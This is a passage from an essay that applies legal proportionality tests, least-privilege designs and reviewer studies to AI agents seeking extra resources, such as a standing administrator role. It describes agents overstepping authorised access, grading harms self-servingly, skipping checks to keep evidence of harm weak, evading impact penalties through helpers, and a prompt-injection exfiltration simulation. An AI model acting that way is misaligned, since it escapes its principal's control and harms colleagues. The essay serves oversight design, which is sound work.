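His main illustration is a dispute over the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay him DM 12,000. The Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression because they might make the magazine's staff more timid. "Born murderer" appeared among a string of silly invented surnames, so the harm to the officer was moderate at most. Dividing the serious interference (4) by the moderate harm (2) gives 2, and the damages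 for that phrase failed. "Cripple" was a serious humiliation (4), so the ratio was 1, and the court let that part of the judgment stand.

The same arithmetic applies to D. Because B is available, D adds only five percentage points, a light gain scored 1. If the agent is sure of that gain, its reliability is also 1. The role stops other teams' jobs and outlasts the task, a serious intrusion scored 4. If the evidence of that harm is plausible but incomplete, its reliability is 1/2. With equal abstract weights, the ratio is (4 × 1/2) ÷ (1 × 1) = 2, so D fails. If the evidence of harm drops to the lowest grade, 1/4, the ratio is (4 × 1/4) ÷ (1 × 1) = 1, a tie.

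When a measure harms several interests, Alexy's extended version adds their weights, provided that they do not overlap. A reviewer could split D's intrusion into two harms: the displaced jobs, a moderate harm of 2 that the agent can confirm in the job queue, and the lasting role, a serious harm of 4 at reliability 1/4. Their weights add up to 3 against a gain of 1, so there is no longer a tie. The split is defensible because the first harm falls on colleagues and the second on the principal's control. But an agent could split its gains in the same way, so someone has to enforce the rule against overlap.

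The result depends on the grades, as Alexy acknowledges. To the complaint that law cannot be reduced to arithmetic, he replies that each number stands for a proposition, such as "this interference is serious", which needs an argument. The 4 for "cripple" rested on a moral view about humiliation. Borowski likewise calls the formula a mathematical structure that cannot justify any conclusion alone. An agent that graded the administrator role as a light intrusion would get a ratio of 1/2 and go ahead. The formula's practical advantage over prose is that someone other than the agent can set the grades. A principal could publish a short list in advance, on which any access that outlasts its task counts as 4, and leave the agent to supply only the facts.

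### Who wins a tie

Alexy says that when the ratio is exactly 1, the state may adopt the measure but need not, so the legislature has discretion. This matters to him because critics accuse his theory of letting constitutional law decide everything. Borowski adds that the discretion belongs to the body whose decision is under review, not to the court. In his example, parliament limits the nitrogen oxide that brown-coal power stations may emit. Because the burden on business and the remaining damage to the environment both fall in the middle of the scale, the court must accept the limit, though parliament could lawfully have chosen another.

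By that logic an agent could take the administrator role at a tie, and its reviewer would have to allow it. But the reasons for a legislature's freedom don't apply to an agent, which nobody elected. Voters choose a parliament to settle contested questions, and judges who overrode it at every tie would take over its job. Borowski himself notes that the formula's structure does not determine which side gets the benefit of the doubt. Lawyers usually give it to the government, so a measure fails only if the harm outweighs the gain. A designer can instead require the gain to outweigh the harm, so that the agent is refused at a tie.

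The choice matters because ties are common on a coarse scale. Three grades on each side make nine pairings, three of them ties. Borowski describes a finer scale of nine grades, doubling from 1 to 256, on which only nine of 81 pairings tie. To use the finer scale, the grader must tell a "moderate-serious" intrusion from a "serious-light" one, which may be impossible for a login.

A worse problem with the tie in D's case is that it came from ignorance. The agent had weaker evidence of the harm, and the formula discounts harms on that basis. If the agent looked at the job queue and confirmed the damage, the reliability would rise to 1 and the ratio to 4, so an agent that wants the role does better not to look. The *Galić* standard for attacks in war rules out the same excuse by requiring a commander to make reasonable use of the information available. A scoring program could do the same by counting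 every intrusion at full reliability until the agent has checked. It could also require a minimum standard of proof for the claimed gain, since Borowski points out that some fields, such as criminal law, may call for an all-or-nothing threshold instead of a discount. Agents' forecasts of their own success are seldom certain. If the 97% were only plausible, the ratio in the tied case would be 2.

### The same choice in dollars

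Companies already measure many gains and harms in money, so a simpler calculation omits the grades and multiplies each option's chance of success by $5,000, the value of success.

| Option | Expected value of the result | Extra cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 4 allotted processors | $4,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| B: 8 pool processors | $4,600 | $400 | $4,200 |
| C: 32 rented processors | $4,800 | $3,000 | $1,800 |
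| D: administrator role | $4,850 | $0 | $4,850 |

Barak's advice to weigh the extra benefit against the extra harm fits this table well. Moving from A to B adds $600 of benefit for $400 of cost. Moving from B to C adds $200 of benefit for another $2,600 of cost, which no sensible principal would approve. Where the harm is a bill that the principal pays, the money calculation is hard to improve on, because it rules out C without a debate over whether $3,000 is a moderate or a serious intrusion.

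D is $650 ahead of B because it adds $250 in expected value and saves the $400 charge. The table omits the displaced jobs and the access that stays open after Friday. Suppose the role delays five jobs at an average cost of $90 each and leaves a 1% chance of a security incident costing $25,000. Those harms add up to $700, and D loses by $50. If the chance of an incident is 0.5%, they add up to $575, and D wins by $75. The decision therefore depends on whether the chance is 1% or 0.5%, which no agent could determine from the evidence it would have.

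Another weakness of pricing the displaced jobs is that the other teams absorb the $450 while the agent's principal keeps the gain. German constitutional law has dealt with a similar problem. The state of Hesse required publishers to give public libraries a free copy of every book. The Constitutional Court accepted the aim but held that the state must compensate publishers for whom the burden was especially heavy, such as those printing costly art books in small numbers. An organisation could likewise compensate the other teams by charging the agent's budget for every job it displaces. The agent would then have the same reason to avoid displacing jobs as to avoid any other cost. This would be harder to do for standing access, because there is no equally obvious party to compensate.

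### Earlier attempts to compute the judgement

Legal theorists and engineers have been trying to mechanise this kind of reasoning for some time. Giovanni Sartor, who works on computable models of law, deals in *The Logic of Proportionality* (2013) with magnitudes that people can compare without putting numbers on them. He developed a more general quantitative treatment in 2018. Comparisons without numbers still obey rules. If a harm grows while the gain stays the same, the case for the measure cannot get stronger. This rule would make a good automatic test of an agent's scoring program. If raising only the graded harm in a thousand past requests turns any refusal into an approval, the program is faulty.

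Sartor also co-wrote *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to assess AI systems under the EU's AI Act. The method uses defeasible reasoning, a kind of logic in which new information can overturn a conclusion. An assessor lists the situations in which somebody might deploy a system, ranks the affected rights for each situation, and records which rights the deployment promotes or demotes. If it demotes the top-ranked right, the next right down takes priority. In one example, a developer trains a system on clinical data without consent during a lethal pandemic. Privacy ranks above public health, but the deployment demotes privacy, so public health prevails.

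The rights' positions in the list determine the score. In a list of two rights, the top one is worth 2 and the other 1. The score adds the value of each right that prevails and subtracts the value of each right that the deployment demotes, so the pandemic system scores 1 − 2 = −1. The assessor then looks for the set of uses with the highest total. In the Friday example, with the principal's control ranked above task success, D scores −1 because it serves the task but demotes control, while B scores 3 because it serves the task and leaves control intact.

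The result is sensible, but the score depends only on rank, so a one-minute administrator role would score the same as a permanent one. Ferrigno and colleagues describe a framework for assessing whole systems before deployment, and leave the full formal model and the algorithms to later work. The framework's most useful feature for agents may be its defeasible reasoning, under which an approval to rent processors because the pool is full would lapse once the agent learned that the pool had room.

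Weapons researchers came closer to a working program. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin described an "ethical governor", a component that sat between the software proposing to fire and the weapon itself. It checked each proposal against prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and it required an order to fire. If the proposal passed, the governor searched the available weapons, aiming patterns and firing positions for a combination that would probably destroy the target while keeping civilian damage within a limit, which rose with the target's military importance. If it found none, the weapon did not fire.

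Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in simulation. The military importance of the target was an input, so someone had to make one of the hardest judgements before the calculation began. In *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic doubted that a robot could judge proportionality at all, since the law relies on what a reasonable commander would decide. The same month, the US Defense Department issued a directive requiring autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It kept the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Arkin's design has held up better than his calculation. It required authorisation before weighing, separated the component that refused from the one that proposed, and made inaction the default.

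### Scoring the change in an agent's power

Using money or grades requires someone to estimate the harm of standing access. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, 2020) presents a method from reinforcement learning (training a program by reward) that avoids estimating each harm separately. The designer gives the agent extra goals that are unrelated to its task and may be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each extra goal after acting and after doing nothing. The average size of the difference, multiplied by a factor the designer sets, is subtracted from the agent's reward. Increases in ability reduce the reward just as decreases do, so the agent loses reward for gaining power even if it never uses it.

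To illustrate how this would treat D, suppose the extra goals are reading another team's files, restarting a shared server and running a very large job. With only its own processors, the agent's chances of achieving them are 0, 0 and 0.2. The administrator role raises all three to 0.9, an average change of about 0.83. Eight pool processors raise only the last one, to 0.4, an average change of about 0.07. D was $650 ahead of B in the money calculation, so it loses to B once the designer charges more than about $850 per full point of average change. Somebody still has to choose the price, but one price covers every kind of access, and the agent does not need a forecast of security incidents.

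Turner and colleagues tested the idea in small grid worlds, where the agents avoided side effects that ordinary reward training produced. A follow-up paper the same year, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life and found that a single randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce side effects while the agents still did well at their tasks. But Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2020 that an agent might get around the penalty by building a helper to hold the power in its place. The penalty also measures changes only in the agent's own abilities, so cancelling a colleague's job counts only if it affects one of the extra goals. An agent built on a language model has no ready-made estimates of how well it could achieve arbitrary goals, and would have to guess them.

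### Duarte's two-step formula

Some lawyers who accept using a formula think Alexy chose the wrong one. Duarte (2021), in *From constitutional discretion to the positivist weight formula*, proposed a replacement, and Duarte (2026), in *Una vez más*, restates and defends it. He starts from two rules in Alexy's own theory. One is the Law of Balancing. The other requires the factual premises for an interference to be more certain the heavier the interference is. Duarte argues that each rule sets a separate minimum, and that a formula that multiplies everything together lets a measure make up for breaking one rule by doing well on the other.

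In his version, the reviewer first divides the gains by the losses, and the measure fails if the answer is below 1. If it passes, the reviewer divides the certainty of the factual premises by the losses, and again the answer must be at least 1. The reviewer scores certainty on the same rising scale as gains and losses.

D fails the first step, which divides the gain by the loss, because its gain of 1 and loss of 4 give 1/4. Weak evidence of the harm does not change this result, so the tie that was a problem for the weight formula does not arise. B passes because its gain over A, twelve percentage points, might be graded 2 against a light intrusion of 1, and a certainty of 1 is enough for so small a loss.

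Duarte ends with a case in which the two formulas give opposite results. On the nine-grade scale, the gain and the loss are both 64. The abstract weights are 128 for the interest that gains and 32 for the one that loses, and the premises on both sides have a reliability of just 1/16. In Alexy's formula the equal reliabilities cancel, and the measure passes by four to one. In Duarte's, the gain matches the loss, but a certainty of 16 against a loss of 64 gives 1/4, so the measure fails. This is probably his most important point for agents. An agent that guessed at both the benefit and the harm of a large acquisition would pass Alexy's test as easily as one that knew the facts, while Duarte's rule requires good evidence for a large intrusion, whatever the gain.

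He also rejects abstract weight, calling it a "moral parasite". He argues that proportionality in the strict sense does not refer to it, and that any real difference in importance should appear in the reasons for grading a particular loss or gain. This is a serious objection for a court choosing between constitutional rights of equal rank. It has less force for an agent, because a principal is entitled to rank its own interests beforehand, for example by putting control over the agent above speed.

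Duarte's mechanism for judicial restraint transfers badly to AI agents. He recognises that graders will differ, so a court should intervene only if the ratio falls clearly short, for instance below 1/2, and a more deferential court might wait until it falls below 1/8. Courts owe legislatures that margin because of the separation of powers, which doesn't apply between a reviewer and an agent, so the reviewer can require a ratio of at least 1.

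### Whether the grades are numbers

All of these ratios assume that a serious harm is four times as bad as a light one, and many lawyers deny that the grades support this. Light, moderate and serious are ranks. A reviewer can see from them which harm is worse but not by how much, and dividing one rank by another has no clear meaning. The result for D therefore depends on which numbers are assigned to the grades. With grades of 1, 2 and 4 and a reliability of 1/4, the ratio was exactly 1, a tie. With grades of 1, 2 and 3 it would be 3/4, and the agent could take the role. With grades of 1, 10 and 15 it would be 3.75, and D would fail by a wide margin. All three sets keep the same order, so the order alone cannot settle this case. It can settle easier cases, such as when the evidence on both sides is equally good and a serious harm outweighs a light gain under any of these numberings.

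Silva Sampaio (2026), in *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte*, thinks this problem defeats Duarte's formula too. He accepts much of the approach, including the idea that proportionality only marks the outer limit of a decision-maker's discretion. But he objects that a precise scale of measurement brings back the old complaint that judges are comparing things with no common unit. He would replace the formula with a "reasons model" that draws on the philosophy of practical reasoning. He also questions the second division. He finds it odd to test certainty separately when doubt about the facts already affects how large the losses seem, and he thinks it is unclear whether anyone can compare an amount of certainty with an amount of loss.

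Duarte replies that the scale has fixed ends: a completely satisfied norm counts as 256, and one emptied of content counts as 1. A grader estimates where a measure leaves the norm on that scale, comparing it with other measures if necessary. He concedes that the scale is imprecise but defends the doubling, arguing that losing the same amount of a freedom again hurts more when some of it has already gone. Grading this way is almost practical for shared machines, because an acquisition that leaves other teams a quarter of their usual capacity takes them from 256 to 64. It is much harder to say what would count as a quarter of the usual control over an agent.

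Maranhão and Sgarbi (2026), in *Comentarios sobre "Una vez más"*, defend balancing models without relying on exact numbers. In their view, a balancing model represents how people reason with imprecise magnitudes, and the weight of a right does not need to have a true value. Many sets of weights could explain any single judgment. A series of judgments on the same subject rules some of them out, because a court that ranked press freedom above privacy in one case cannot simply reverse the ranking in the next. The model therefore works as a check on consistency. They think Duarte's formula lacks this check, since a decision-maker could settle two identical cases in opposite ways as long as each result met the minimum.

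They add that machine learning could search for the weights that best explain a body of past decisions and use them to predict new ones. An organisation with a few hundred decided requests from its agents could try this instead of arguing in the abstract about whether a standing role is worth 4 or 15. But the fitted weights would reproduce whatever the reviewers had done, so if managers had been approving administrator roles without reading the requests, the program would give those roles a low weight.

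## The case for fixed limits and an outside reviewer

Sceptics reject the assumption behind both a form and a formula, that an agent may take a resource if its reasons are good enough. They want a person to decide beforehand what the agent may take, and software to enforce that decision. Someone with the power to refuse would apply the legal test to any request for more.

### Authorisation comes before the first stage

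In law, proportionality limits how an actor uses a power it already has. Under Article 5 of the EU treaty, the principle of conferral limits the EU to the powers its member states gave it, and proportionality governs how it uses them. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive that banned almost all tobacco advertising, because the rules on the internal market gave the legislature no power to pass so broad a ban. The Court therefore did not need to consider Germany's argument that the ban was also disproportionate.

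The European Court of Human Rights asks its questions in the same order. Afonso da Silva (2023), in *Balancing may be everywhere, but the proportionality test is not*, lists them: was there an interference, did the law prescribe it, did it have a legitimate aim, and was it necessary in a democratic society? In *Malone v. United Kingdom* (1984), the police had tapped an antique dealer's telephone on a minister's warrant, and an English judge had held the tapping lawful because nothing forbade it. The European Court found that English law was not clear enough about when officials could tap a line. The interference was not "in accordance with the law", so the court saw no need to ask whether it was necessary.

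The case for option D in the Friday example, the administrator role, rests on the English judge's reasoning. Nothing in the system forbids the role, since the agent's account technically allows it. But Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, that holding a valid credential does not settle whether a particular action is authorised. The action must also fall within what the right person delegated for the task. Nobody decided that this agent should run as an administrator to finish this computation, so D fails before the first stage, and its 97% chance of success and the tie in the weight formula are irrelevant. Option B, the shared pool, has a request procedure, so the agent can get authorisation from whoever runs the pool.

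Some security software already checks separately whether an action is authorised and whether the task needs it. *SkillScope* (2026), a system that checks the reusable instruction packages agents load, counts an action as over-privileged if it fails either test. In the experiments in *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026), a reviewed list fixes which actions and resources each task may use, and the agent's model cannot write or extend the list. The researchers supplied those lists themselves, so it remains unclear who would write one for every task in a busy company.

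Supporters of the staged test can fairly reply that authorisations are often vague. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user who writes "triage these tickets" states a goal but sets no boundary that a machine could check. Somebody has to work out what the instruction covers, which will often mean asking what the task reasonably requires. The company card in Option C raises the same difficulty. Proportionality can help by favouring the narrower reading of an unclear permission, but it cannot help where nobody gave permission.

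The law sometimes accepts necessity in place of consent. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a steamship finished unloading just as a violent storm arrived, and the crew kept it tied to the dock. Minnesota's Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently but still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage to the dock. An agent could conceivably face a similar emergency, but a Friday deadline worth $5,000 is not one, especially when the agent can send a message and wait for the answer.

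### A test for somebody else's decision

Afonso da Silva argues that the proportionality test belongs to judicial review, in which a court checks a law or an executive act against the constitution. At every stage, the court assesses a "measure" that somebody must already have chosen. Alexy uses the *Titanic* case to illustrate the weight formula, but in Afonso da Silva's reading, the German court balanced two interests there without applying the proportionality test. Nobody had challenged the rule that allows damages for an insult, and the judges were only working out how far it reached. The court did apply the test when tobacco companies challenged compulsory health warnings. It asked whether the regulation was suitable and necessary before it balanced the interests.

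On this account, the test doesn't determine which measure to use when several pass. If requests for six, eight and ten processors from the pool were all proportionate, an agent would need some other reason to pick one.

He also thinks the test depends on who holds which powers. In a country where only the constitutional court may strike down statutes, a trial judge cannot use the test, because the judge could not strike down a statute that failed it. By the same logic, an agent's reviewer needs the power to refuse the agent's plans. An agent that finds its own plan disproportionate can drop it, but its principal cannot count on that.

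The law of war poses a difficulty for such a strict view, because a commander must judge proportionality before an attack without a court present. But the commander answers to superiors and may face prosecution afterwards, so the commander's judgment is not final. Afonso da Silva himself allows some flexibility, since he accepts that the test can compare other kinds of rules with a higher norm. A principal's written policy could serve as the higher norm for an agent.

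A burden of proof also means little without an outside reviewer, because an agent that judges its own requests has nobody else to persuade. At the European Court of Human Rights, the state must show a pressing social need for the interference and show that its means were proportionate, according to a passage that Afonso da Silva quotes from Alec Stone Sweet and Jud Mathews. In Canada, *Oakes* puts the same burden on whoever defends a limit on a right. This makes sense because governments have the studies and know which alternatives they rejected. An agent likewise knows what it tried, while the colleague whose job vanished from the queue may not know that an agent was responsible. Missing evidence should therefore count against the agent's request.

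Courts also decide how closely to review a measure. The margin of appreciation is the room that the Strasbourg court leaves to national authorities. It was wide in *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), where the court accepted the seizure of a schoolbook with a frank section on sex, reasoning that national authorities knew their country's moral climate better than it did. It was narrow in *Smith and Grady*, the case about gay people in the armed forces, because the policy reached into the most intimate part of private life. The court also faulted the English judges in that case for asking only whether the policy was irrational, a threshold so high that it kept them from considering proportionality at all. Urgency can weaken review too. Popelier (2021) notes that, during the pandemic, critics in France and Belgium accused the Council of State of deferring cases and neglecting its monitoring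 role.

A reviewer could reasonably defer to an agent on technical matters, such as how much faster a computation runs on eight more processors, but would have no similar reason to defer on how long other teams should wait.

### Whether a person or a second model can be the judge

A human reviewer restores the separation only if they examine what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve because they face constant permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's prompts. Most of those prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of inattention.

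A blog post by Hyrax gives more direct, though secondhand, evidence. In the test it describes, people caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier blocked 937. People blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. According to the same post, users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to read carefully when questions are large and infrequent, which suggests asking a person about the whole job and leaving the individual steps to software.

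Anthropic now lets a classifier, a second model that screens each action, do most of the approving by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the classifier may let risky actions through when the user's intent is ambiguous. A test reposted in BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* examined such cases in 128 scenarios built from routine jobs like deleting old branches and restarting services. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that should have been stopped (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 that were fine. Anthropic had reported a 17% miss rate on real actions of this overeager kind.

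The repost is a weak source, and another AI model did much of the labelling. Still, the contrast with the 89% in the Hyrax post is plausible, because it is easier to recognise a destructive command than to recognise that an ordinary one goes beyond what the user meant. Option D is one of the harder cases, since taking the role would not look like an attack.

A reviewer also needs facts that do not come from the agent. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) want any explanation shown to a resource's owner to come from records that the system issuing credentials already holds, such as the task, the access requested and what the session has accessed so far. A second model that reads only the agent's own account of its needs would have no independent evidence to check that account against.

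### Many small acquisitions

Suppose an agent judges that another $300 of rented processing will raise its chance of finishing from 80% to 88%. An eight-point better chance at a $5,000 success is worth $400, so the purchase passes the test. The job stalls, the chance falls back to 80%, and the agent makes the same calculation again. If this keeps happening, every purchase passes, but after four the agent has spent $1,200, more than the $1,000 that going from 80% to certainty would have been worth. After ten it has spent $3,000, as much as Option C costs.

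This could not happen if each gain were real and separate, because ten trades that each do more good than harm must also do so together. Here the agent counted the same hoped-for gain ten times. A series can also go wrong when the combined harm is greater than the sum of the separate harms, as is often the case with permissions. Reading customer records may be acceptable for a task, as may reading incoming email and sending replies. An agent with all three permissions can obey an instruction hidden in an email and send the records to a stranger.

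Germany's Constitutional Court faced a version of this problem in 2005, in a case where police had tracked a suspect by GPS while also watching him in other ways. The court upheld the tracking but warned that measures that are acceptable individually can be unacceptable in combination. It expected prosecutors to keep track of every measure in use against the same person. The equivalent for an agent is a running total of the resources it has acquired, which no single request form contains.

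Authorisation software is poor at limiting cumulative use. Surapani and colleagues compared ten families of mechanisms with seven requirements and found that this requirement was the least satisfied. None of the mechanisms they reviewed checks everything an agent has learned or combined against the scope of the original task.

Parkinson and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Their agent starts with a small baseline of access and can borrow more, up to limits that its owner sets, by paying from a budget that refills over time. The price per minute depends on everything the agent holds above its baseline:

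Price per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), where s = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

- w is the power of each borrowed permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering.
- h starts at 1 and rises when the agent has made many recent requests, including refused ones.
- φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session has already touched. With three forbidden properties (untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send things out), touching one makes s equal to 1.5 and touching two makes it 3. The system refuses the third at any price.

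An agent gains nothing by splitting a large request into small ones, because the amount deducted from its budget depends on the total power it holds. The owner also gets a firm bound, since over any period the power borrowed multiplied by the time held cannot exceed the starting budget plus the refill, unless the owner adds more. With a budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, an agent can use at most 900 units in an hour, enough to hold five write permissions throughout.

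In a simulated attack, an agent summarising public issues reads a hidden instruction to collect the user's private code. It requests one private repository a minute, and the charge rises from 3.5 units a minute to 49.3 by the eighth repository. The ninth would exceed the agent's budget, and the owner gets one alarming request for 22 repositories instead of 22 ordinary-looking prompts. The ban on the third property stops the agent from publishing the code.

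Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they present the design as a proposal that is untested on real agents. They also concede that it limits exposure but not harm, since a leak can take seconds. Supporters of the legal test can argue that a running total answers much of the objection, because a reviewer could apply all four stages to the sum. The agent could do the same, but only if it keeps an honest record of what it has taken.

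### Temporary access and its renewal

Experiments suggest caution about using an expiry date to make an acquisition milder, even though courts and legislators treat time limits as a mark of proportionality. The Israel Democracy Institute summarises these experiments as evidence for a "sunset clause paradox". In *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*, Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) asked Jewish Israelis in an online panel whether security interrogators should have the power to use physical force on suspects.

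In the first experiment, with 1,206 people, 59.2% approved the power when it was presented as new. Among people told that it was already in force and about to expire, 74.8% approved extending it. Whether the power had existed for six months or five years made no significant difference. Respondents were not told whether it had worked, though some may have assumed that it had.

A time limit on a new power had much less effect. A temporary version was approved by 60.2% of people and a permanent one by 55.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The time limit mattered more when people could compare options. In the third experiment, with 395 people, 43.8% chose one of the temporary versions, 17.5% the permanent one and 38.7% neither. The 61.3% who chose either a temporary or a permanent version is close to the approval in the first experiment, so the temporary option may mostly have attracted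 people who would otherwise have accepted a permanent power. Still, in each of the first two experiments, about 11% of those who refused the version they first saw accepted a shorter one.

The respondents were members of the public answering a question about torture, and a manager renewing a login may behave differently. The renewal effect is still worth guarding against because it favours letting the agent keep whatever it already has. If an agent's administrator role expires on Friday evening and the agent asks for another week, the reviewer should see a new request with the original question attached, rather than an "extend" button that encourages them to treat the existing role as normal.

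An expiry date can also come too late, leaving a permission in force after the reason for it has gone. For example, an agent might still be allowed to rent processors after the shared pool has emptied. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products. In twelve, the approval did not cover what the agent did, and in five it remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. Santos-Grueiro then tested five models on tasks where approvals could lapse. Prompt notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised actions by three of the models, but fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have discovered the change by checking. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service carrying out an action should verify the approval at that moment, so that the check does not depend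 on the agent.

### What fixed limits catch and what they get wrong

Enforcing a spending cap takes one comparison of two numbers, and enforcing a ban on administrator roles for agent accounts is even simpler. Neither requires the agent to be honest or to reason well. The principle of least privilege applies the same approach to access, though organisations rarely follow it. Parkinson and colleagues cite an analysis of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, which found that 99.8% had more access than they needed.

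Companies set access by role, so an agent in the finance department gets whatever finance staff might need, whether its task is to pay an invoice or to read one. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested narrower access on an invented company with six departments, 600 written tasks and fifteen permissions weighted by risk. Limits by role removed 27.9% of the exposure that full access would create. Adding a small model that read each task description and predicted the permissions the task needed raised this to 84.4%.

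The small model withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks, and the 84.4% figure counts those wrongly withheld permissions as exposure removed. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general model, did so in 11% of tasks but granted more unnecessary permissions. Neither model met the standard Noyan had set beforehand for real use, which required high precision and fewer than 10% of tasks missing a necessary permission. Fixed bans on combinations of permissions, derived from the company's policy, added nothing measurable when used with the small model. Without the small model, they blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks, depending on the department.

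Other systems set limits differently. *PRISM* (2026) groups past tasks into roles and keeps only the permissions each role seems to need. It cut permissions per role by 78.3%, with agents completing 78.2% of their tasks. In *Beyond OAuth* (2026), a model turns the user's request into code, and ordinary software then derives exact rules from the code. The rules blocked all 634 hostile calls in the tests, and the system asked the user when a request left a detail open. Surapani and colleagues caution that someone who can tamper with the request can make the permissions too broad.

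They also describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A guard close to the model has information about the task but is easier to bypass. A guard at the database or the payment service is hard to bypass, but may receive only a valid credential and no information about the purpose of the request. Neither would detect an agent that has valid access to the shared pool and fills it with needless jobs, so that case requires a quota.

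### Rules and standards

Lawyers have long debated whether to govern conduct by rules, such as a speed limit, or by standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Proportionality is a standard, and a spending cap is a rule. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares the effort each requires. A rule takes more effort to write because somebody must settle its content in advance, while a standard takes more effort to apply because everyone who meets it must figure out what it requires. Rules therefore save effort overall when the same situation comes up often, as it does when agents request processors.

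Fixed limits work poorly in cases their drafters did not foresee. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, Justice Cardozo noted that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, since a train might arrive while the driver walked back to the car. He left the jury to decide whether the driver had been careful enough.

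A $500 cap would go wrong in similar ways. In the Friday example, it allows B and refuses C, which is right when success is worth $5,000. If success were worth $100,000, C's extra four percentage points would be worth $4,000 and cost an extra $2,600, so the cap would block a purchase the principal would want. The cap would also allow B on an afternoon when the pool was full and a colleague's job was more urgent. Unless the cap covers the whole task, an agent could also make two $499 purchases.

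These errors are a reason to provide a way to request exceptions to the cap, but not to let the agent decide when to ignore it, because the agent most inclined to exceed the cap would then be making the decision. The legal test suits such requests quite well. The reviewer has a specific measure to examine, the requesting party has to justify it, and there should be few enough requests for a person to read them.

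The principal would still have to revise the limits as the work changes. Parkinson and colleagues suggest counting how often an agent borrows each permission, then proposing to the owner that frequently borrowed ones be added to the baseline and unused ones removed. They add that regular use shows a need but doesn't show that permanent access is safe. An owner who accepts each proposal because the agent has handled the permission well so far would be making the same choice that most of the Israeli respondents made about the interrogators.

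## Can a machine check the aim and whether the resource serves it?

Software can enforce a spending cap without knowing what the money is for, but a reviewer deciding whether to lift the cap needs to know what the agent wants the resource for and whether it would help. Courts usually settle both points quickly. Whether a program could do the same depends heavily on who wrote down the aim and how they worded it.

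### Closed lists and open standards

Articles 8 to 11 of the European Convention protect private life, religion, expression and assembly. The second paragraph of each article has a closed list of aims that can justify a restriction, such as preventing crime or protecting health or morals. As the Council of Europe's *Articles 8-11* points out, the lists vary from article to article, so a state can lose a case by relying on an aim that the relevant article doesn't list. In *Nolan and K. v. Russia* (2009), Russia excluded a man because it considered his religious activities a threat to national security. National security is on the lists for private life, expression and assembly, but not on the list for religion. Russia had offered no other aim, so the exclusion violated the Convention.

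Canada has no list of legitimate aims. Under *Oakes*, the objective must be "pressing and substantial", which Department of Justice Canada's *Section 1* explains as important enough to justify limiting a right. A program would have no obvious way to judge that importance except by copying earlier judgments.

A closed list of the purposes a principal allows looks easier to automate, because a program can compare it with the purpose on the agent's form, but it excludes little unless its entries are narrow. Korff (2008), in *The Standard Approach under Articles 8-11 ECHR and Article 2 ECHR*, notes that the Convention words its permitted aims in sweeping terms. A company that allowed its agents to acquire resources for "research, operations and customer service" would exclude almost nothing.

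In *Legitimate Aims, Illegitimate Aims and the E.Ct.H.R*, Orcan (2022) found at least 111 judgments up to November 2020 in which the European Court held that a state had failed this stage. He sorts the failures into three types: the state named no aim, named one that could not justify the measure, or named one it was not really pursuing. Software could easily catch the first type, since the purpose line would be empty.

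The European Court of Human Rights sometimes supplies an aim when the government has not stated one. In *Surikov v. Ukraine* (2017), the government did not comment on its aims, and the Court identified four. In *Young, James and Webster v. United Kingdom* (1981), the government had said it would not try to justify any interference the Court found, but the Court still supplied an aim. A reviewer of AI agents should not do this. A language model that receives a request with no stated purpose can produce a plausible one in a second, and the agent would then not have to justify its request.

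### Mixed and pretended aims

In most cases, as Möller says, courts look for an objective justification, whatever the decision-makers' motives. Article 18 of the Convention is an exception because it forbids states to restrict rights for any purpose other than the permitted ones. According to its guide to the article, the European Court of Human Rights used to presume good faith and look for proof of bad faith, but now tries to assess objectively whether the state had an ulterior purpose.

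Many measures have several purposes, and an improper one does not by itself breach Article 18. The Court asks which purpose was predominant, that is, which one mainly drove the authorities. Authorities can genuinely pursue a legitimate aim and still use it as cover for another purpose. If an agent takes the administrator role (option D) partly to finish the job and partly because the role might be useful later, a reviewer would have to decide which reason mattered more.

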